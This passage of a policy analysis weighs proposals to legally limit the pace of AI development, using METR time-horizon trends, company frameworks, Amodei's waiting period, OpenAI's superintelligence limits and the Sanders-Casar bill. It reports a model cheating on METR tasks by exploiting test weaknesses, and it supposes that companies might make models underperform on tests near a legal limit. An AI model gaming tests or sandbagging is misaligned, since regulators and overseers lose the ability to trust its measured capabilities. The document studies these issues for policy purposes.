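The fastest forecast is about twice the slowest after six months and 22 times the slowest after two years. By then, the slowest forecast is five weeks of work and the fastest is more than two years of work. By this method, the foreseeable future might be a year for AI, compared with 45 years for the polar bear.

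The seal case suggests a more generous approach, because the judges accepted projections that agreed on direction even though the speed was uncertain. All three fits project that in under two years models will complete software tasks that take a working month. An agency could call that level foreseeable without choosing among the fits, but it would have to choose if it needed to show that models would reach that level before a twelve-month rulemaking ended.

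### What the AI record lacks

Foreseeing a capability is different from foreseeing harm. The Ninth Circuit held in 2001 that evidence of shrinking habitat does not justify a listing unless the agency explains how the loss threatens the animal's survival. Courts upheld the polar bear and seal listings because biologists could explain that link, and in Hudson Bay they could show thinner females and fewer bears. METR's curve tracks capability, much as a chart of sea ice tracks habitat, but does not show the resulting harm. The July attack on Hugging Face is the closest thing to early evidence of harm, but one break-in doesn't show how the danger grows as models improve.

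The climate models are based on known physics, while METR's doubling times are only fits to past results. The trend could continue for years, but no comparable theory explains why it must.

The Act also names the outcome it exists to prevent, which is extinction. The phrase "in danger of extinction" sets no numerical threshold, and a judge in the polar bear litigation called it ambiguous, but extinction itself is well understood. An AI statute could name loss of human control as the outcome to prevent, but that phrase has no agreed meaning.

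Rivalry between countries makes strict duties harder to justify for AI. The Arctic countries manage polar bears together under agreements, and none of them gains if its own bears die out first, but a limit on an American AI company could help a Chinese one. That is a reason to start with reporting and security duties, which would barely slow a company down. It is also a reason to be wary of copying the rule that cost plays no part in listing a species, unless the statute lets officials consider cost when they choose the duties.

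AI would be easier to regulate in one respect, because a handful of companies train the most capable models and a regulator could put duties directly on them. The Fish and Wildlife Service, by contrast, could not trace a bear's starvation to any one power station.

The Act's procedure is far too slow to copy, however. The polar bear listing took three years and three months from petition to final rule. If the time horizon kept doubling every 129 days, it would grow more than five-hundredfold in that time. A legislature could avoid most of the delay by writing a threshold for the measurement into the statute, as some proposals to limit the pace of AI would do, so that the milder duties began once the measurement reached it.

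## Proposals to set legal limits on the pace of AI development

By early December 2026, California's advisers, several members of Congress and the heads of two leading AI companies had proposed limits on the pace of AI development, but none of these limits had become law. Such a limit is a pace trigger if it depends on how fast development is moving, or how much of it AI does, rather than on an imminent harm.

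### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's threshold is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the company's earlier pace of progress, and people already disagree about whether this has happened. Even with perfect data, the test would detect the change late. If it takes a year to establish that a doubled pace is sustained, the company will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in two years.

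The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its help, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches "Critical" if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

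A company that doubled its pace of AI development would reach Anthropic's threshold, but it would have to reach five times its original pace to meet OpenAI's speed test for the Critical level.

Both companies wrote these rules for themselves, but the rules have some legal force. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state could therefore act against a company that ignored its own threshold, but it would have a much weaker case if the company had rewritten the threshold first.

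Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a more direct commitment. A company would work out how fast it could advance while staying safe with its current processes, and promise not to go faster. The promise would lapse if keeping it meant falling behind a competitor that was demonstrably less cautious.

### California's cap on automated research

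California's panel recommended that the state be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". A cap limited to that scenario would be easy to avoid, because a company could keep one employee to approve each design. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in its research in August, so a cap on full autonomy would not have restricted that research.

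A more useful cap would limit the amount of automation. To measure it, the panel also proposed requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to a CalMatters article republished by Jefferson Public Radio. Officials currently have little data on this. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI does or on the computing power that companies give to AI-directed experiments. Companies also don't report how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that an AI had.

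The legislature would still have to choose between limiting the share of computing and limiting the amount. Suppose it let companies use up to 20% of their research computing for AI-directed experiments. A company with 100,000 research chips could use 20,000 of them. If it bought another 100,000, it could double its automated research and remain at 20%. A fixed limit of 20,000 chips would prevent that, but better algorithms would let the company do more with the same chips every year.

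The state would also have to define "AI-directed experiment." If a model designs 500 experiments and an engineer quickly approves the list, one company might report that a person directed them and another that the model did, which would make their disclosures impossible to compare.

Companies would supply these figures, but the panel doesn't want the state to take them on trust. Licensed outside organisations would test the companies and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News. That would be an improvement on METR's report on Anthropic, which was heavily redacted.

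### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limits, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Common Dreams (2026) reports that pacing would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

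The wait starts when a company finishes a model, so nobody has to estimate a growth rate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

A required wait between AI models would slow development most once each model takes little time to build. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the one after it. The first five models would take 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, or about 233 days in total, and in theory all later models would arrive within another eight. A 60-day wait between finishing one model and starting the next would stretch the first five to about 473 days, and a 90-day wait to about 593. Even the shorter wait would limit the company to about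 six models a year, however fast the models worked. It would double a 60-day cycle, but make a 7.5-day cycle nine times as long.

The real delay would be smaller, because Amodei's plan would stop only the new model from helping and staff could keep using the previous one. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

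Anthropic has adopted a version of the rule for itself, with a wait of only 14 days and an exemption for safety research. In the example, a 14-day wait would add eight weeks to the first five models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

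The rule would apply only to a model much more capable than its predecessors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, so someone would have to decide which models qualify. If the law set the threshold at a gain of ten points on some index, a company could improve its models nine points at a time and never have to wait. An agency could prevent that by counting the total gain since the company's last wait.

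Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said that its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state AI laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. An official with only the 2026 record could not have shown imminent harm, so she could not have used the draft to act on the trend that Amodei describes. Amodei has since promised that advocating for his five elements will be one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed that someone write a strong bill based on the essay and ask Anthropic whether it supports the bill.

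### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They are concerned that people could lose control of a system that far exceeded human understanding, even if it was designed to follow human intentions. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and human abilities grew. The news article *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does.

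The proposal limits the pace of development by limiting capability. If developers needed nine months to improve their monitoring enough for each new threshold, they could cross at most one threshold every nine months, however quickly they could train models.

OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the N correct pieces probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives two correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as does one that gives each of them 1/4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

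Perplexity takes little computation to measure and does not saturate the way METR's tasks have. However, Diario TI reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the idea on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that companies cut text into different pieces, and a fragment of a word is easier to predict than a whole one. Pachocki also conceded that perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much better at research without lowering its perplexity.

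OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves, and it designates nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for violations. OpenAI does have one good argument for a common standard, because it lost competitive ground when it paused its most capable models in September. A company that slows down alone cannot tell whether its rivals have slowed down too.

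### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

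The bill's permanent ban depends on whether a system has surpassed human intellect, which is hard to judge because models are much better at some kinds of work than at others. The next generation may outperform every mathematician and still be unable to run a small office. The new department would have to decide whether the ban covers such a system, without an agreed technical threshold.

The pause would begin when the law took effect, so it would require no measurement. Companies can now keep training models while Congress debates comprehensive rules, whereas under the bill training would stay paused during that debate, possibly for years if legislators never agreed. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first and the world would lose its benefits.

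Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a narrower bill in September. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026). American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. For example, an Anthropic engineer who uses Claude to write code for the next Claude would need to be able to tell whether that was a crime.

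### How a growth-rate trigger could go wrong

Suppose Congress instead passed a law requiring a company to keep its newest model out of AI research for 60 days if its models' 50% time horizon had been doubling in fewer than 120 days. Officials would calculate the doubling time from METR's figures by comparing the newest model with the company's best from at least eight months earlier.

In January 2026 the comparison would have been between Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 320 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out nine months earlier and had a horizon of 60 minutes. The horizon had doubled 2.4 times in 273 days, or once every 113 days, so Anthropic would have had to wait. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered the value for Opus 4.5 by the full 20% and left the older model's unchanged,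 the doubling time rises to 130 days and no wait would have been required. Anthropic would by then have served most or all of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, shows a bigger problem. The model cheated on some tasks, for example by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the work. METR got three very different horizons depending on how it scored those attempts. The lowest counts them as failures and the highest counts them as successes. The table compares each horizon with GPT-5's, which was 214 minutes about 320 days earlier.

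| METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol | Doubling time since GPT-5 | Does the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | about 192 days | no |
| 71 hours | about 74 days | yes |
| over 270 hours | 51 days or less | yes |

OpenAI would quote METR's first line and the regulator would quote its second. The two higher figures are far above METR's sixteen-hour limit for reliable measurements. But if the law used only the lowest figure and Sol could really do 71-hour tasks, the law would not be triggered during a very fast advance.

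Scoring cheating as failure would also penalise developers for making their models more honest. Suppose Sol's true time horizon is 71 hours, and eight months later OpenAI releases a model that is no more capable but has learned not to cheat. The measured horizon would jump from 11.3 hours to 71, which looks like a doubling every 90 days, so OpenAI would have to wait.

A longer comparison period would reduce these errors but make the trigger slower. Suppose the horizon really doubles every 129 days, but measurement errors can make growth look one doubling larger or smaller than it was. Over eight months, the measured doubling time could be anything from 84 to 279 days. Over two years, the range narrows to between 110 and 157 days, which still includes the 120-day line. A legislature would do better to set the line far enough from the current rate that only a large change could cross it.

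### Whether fast progress is dangerous

Fast AI progress does not show that anyone is in danger. The length of tasks that models can complete might double every month because models had become very good at formatting spreadsheets, and the first model that can help build a virus might appear in a year of slow progress.

People who favour limits answer that speed matters because safety work takes time. A driver in fog should go slowly enough to stop within the distance she can see, even if the road turns out to be empty. Similarly, Amodei wants progress to be slow enough for safety to keep up. On this view, the law should compare the pace of development with the time needed to examine a new model and fix any problems.

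The reply works only if people can learn enough in the time they gain. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists do not know how to reliably judge a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Their objection is strongest against a fixed wait, which ends on the sixtieth day whatever the tests have found. It is weaker against OpenAI's version, which would require a developer to show that its monitoring works, though someone independent would still have to be able to tell good monitoring from bad.

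In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose tying the limit more closely to danger. They would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If automated research crossed that threshold, and only then, they would use incentives to move companies' resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This answers the objection in principle, but it requires the same danger point that researchers have so far failed to agree on.

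### Evidence from the companies being regulated

Nearly all the useful measurements come from the companies that a limit would restrict. Regulators often rely on data from the companies they regulate. EPA, for example, based its case against the weedkiller DCPA on a rat study it had required from the manufacturer. But EPA could compare that study with extensive other research on hormones, while nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its measurements of its own staff.

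Outside evaluators are starting to get better access to AI companies. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. A company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily, so a law that relied on such evaluators would have to guarantee their access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories in order to get more work. California's panel suggested that officials might choose which auditor examines which company.

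Companies normally try to get the best scores they can, but a company close to a legal limit would prefer a bad one. It could compute perplexity on unusually difficult text or tell its model to do poorly in tests. Regulators could make this harder by using several unrelated measures, keeping some tests secret, and checking whether the models perform much better for the company's own researchers than they did in the tests.

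### Rivals abroad

An American limit would not bind companies in China. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new model by the full 90 days, the delays would use up a six-month lead after two models and a twelve-month lead after four. Companies could recover part of that time by working with older models.

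Zhang and colleagues explain that companies in China must register public models that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development. Seventeen leading Chinese companies had already promised to test their models throughout the models' life cycles. But Zhang and colleagues find that the binding rules mostly concern content and security, and that the voluntary measures depend on the companies' goodwill.

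Forethought's exception for a less cautious competitor would protect a company from losing to such a rival, but it could also make the rule ineffective, because nearly every company can name a competitor it considers less careful. An official would have to decide which claims were true, and would need evidence from inside the rival's laboratory to do so.

A better reply applies to companies whose secrets are badly protected. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. If so, an American company that trains a stronger model also strengthens its rival, and spending a few weeks on security could protect more of the company's lead than the delay would lose.

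### Whether a court would accept the line

If a law required companies to wait when their doubling time fell below 120 days, a company at 119 days could object that the cutoff is arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but a driver cannot avoid a fine by showing that the road was safe at one mile an hour above the limit. American courts rarely overturn an economic regulation merely because the legislature could have drawn the line somewhere else.

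An agency would have more trouble than Congress setting a limit, because it has to justify its number with evidence. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time for AI's software skills at seven months, while METR's later fit gives 129 days for the period since 2023. A company's lawyers would ask why the agency chose one over the other. The polar bear ruling suggests that judges will accept an imperfect measure if the agency admits the measure's flaws and has other evidence for the same conclusion. Even a good chart would be a weak basis for the rule on its own.

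A law that simply adopted METR's latest figure would also let a private organisation change who was breaking the law by updating its tests. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January, although the models had not changed. The statute should name a particular version of the measurement, and the agency should adopt a new version only after publishing the change and hearing objections.

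### Whether lighter duties need less proof

A duty to report figures is a much lighter burden than an order to stop training, so it seems odd to demand the same proof for both. Suppose a six-month halt would cost companies $50 billion and, if the danger is real, would prevent a disaster costing $500 billion. The halt is then worth ordering when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 10%. If reporting costs $10 million and raises the chance of preventing the disaster by only one percentage point, it is worth requiring when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.2%.

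Reporting also has the advantage of producing evidence, whereas a halt would mostly show the drawbacks of halting. If companies had to disclose how much computing power AI-directed experiments used, officials would know more in six months than they do now, and they could drop the requirement if the figures gave little cause for concern.

This reasoning has the same weakness as Judge Hand's formula, because a large enough harm would justify a halt at almost any probability. A legislature should also consider how fully it could undo a mistake.

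By that test, reporting to a regulator is easy to reverse, but publication is not. A rival that has read how a company speeds up its research cannot forget it, and Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions in METR's report. A 60- to 90-day wait falls between a reporting duty and a shutdown. The company can still sell its existing models, but if time horizons double every 129 days, a rival that did not have to wait could lengthen its models' time horizon by 38% in 60 days and 62% in 90. A legislature should therefore require stronger evidence for a wait than for reporting, but less than for a shutdown.

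Small duties can also do harm. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules aimed at laboratories with armies of lawyers let the established companies write them and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch. An agency that begins by collecting reports may want to justify its existence by ordering waits. Fist and colleagues try to meet such worries with five criteria for any intervention. It should:

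- target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- create no new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Disclosure of computing power meets most of these criteria if only companies above a certain size have to report. A wait that binds only American companies has trouble meeting the fourth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI developers includes another light duty. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies that sign it must define at least one tier of risk that their models have not yet reached and estimate when they might pass the highest tier, so that the authorities can prepare. The estimate gives officials a date, which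 the 2026 record lacks, though it comes from the company and may be wrong.

A law could attach different duties to the same uncertain measurement. In the GPT-5.6 Sol example, the regulator could use METR's highest figure to decide whether OpenAI had to hand over full test records, and the lowest to decide whether it had to hold the model back. OpenAI would have had to hand over the records but could have gone ahead with the model. Reviewers could then have read the attempts in which Sol cheated and judged whether it could have finished the work honestly. If their estimate was closer to 71 hours than to 11.3, the regulator could have ordered OpenAI to wait, with much better evidence for the order.

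The lighter duties also have a better chance of passing. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, Wiblin reports. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protections and perhaps a kill switch could win such majorities. He expects strong AI rules to have a much harder time unless their supporters weaken them until they are not especially useful.
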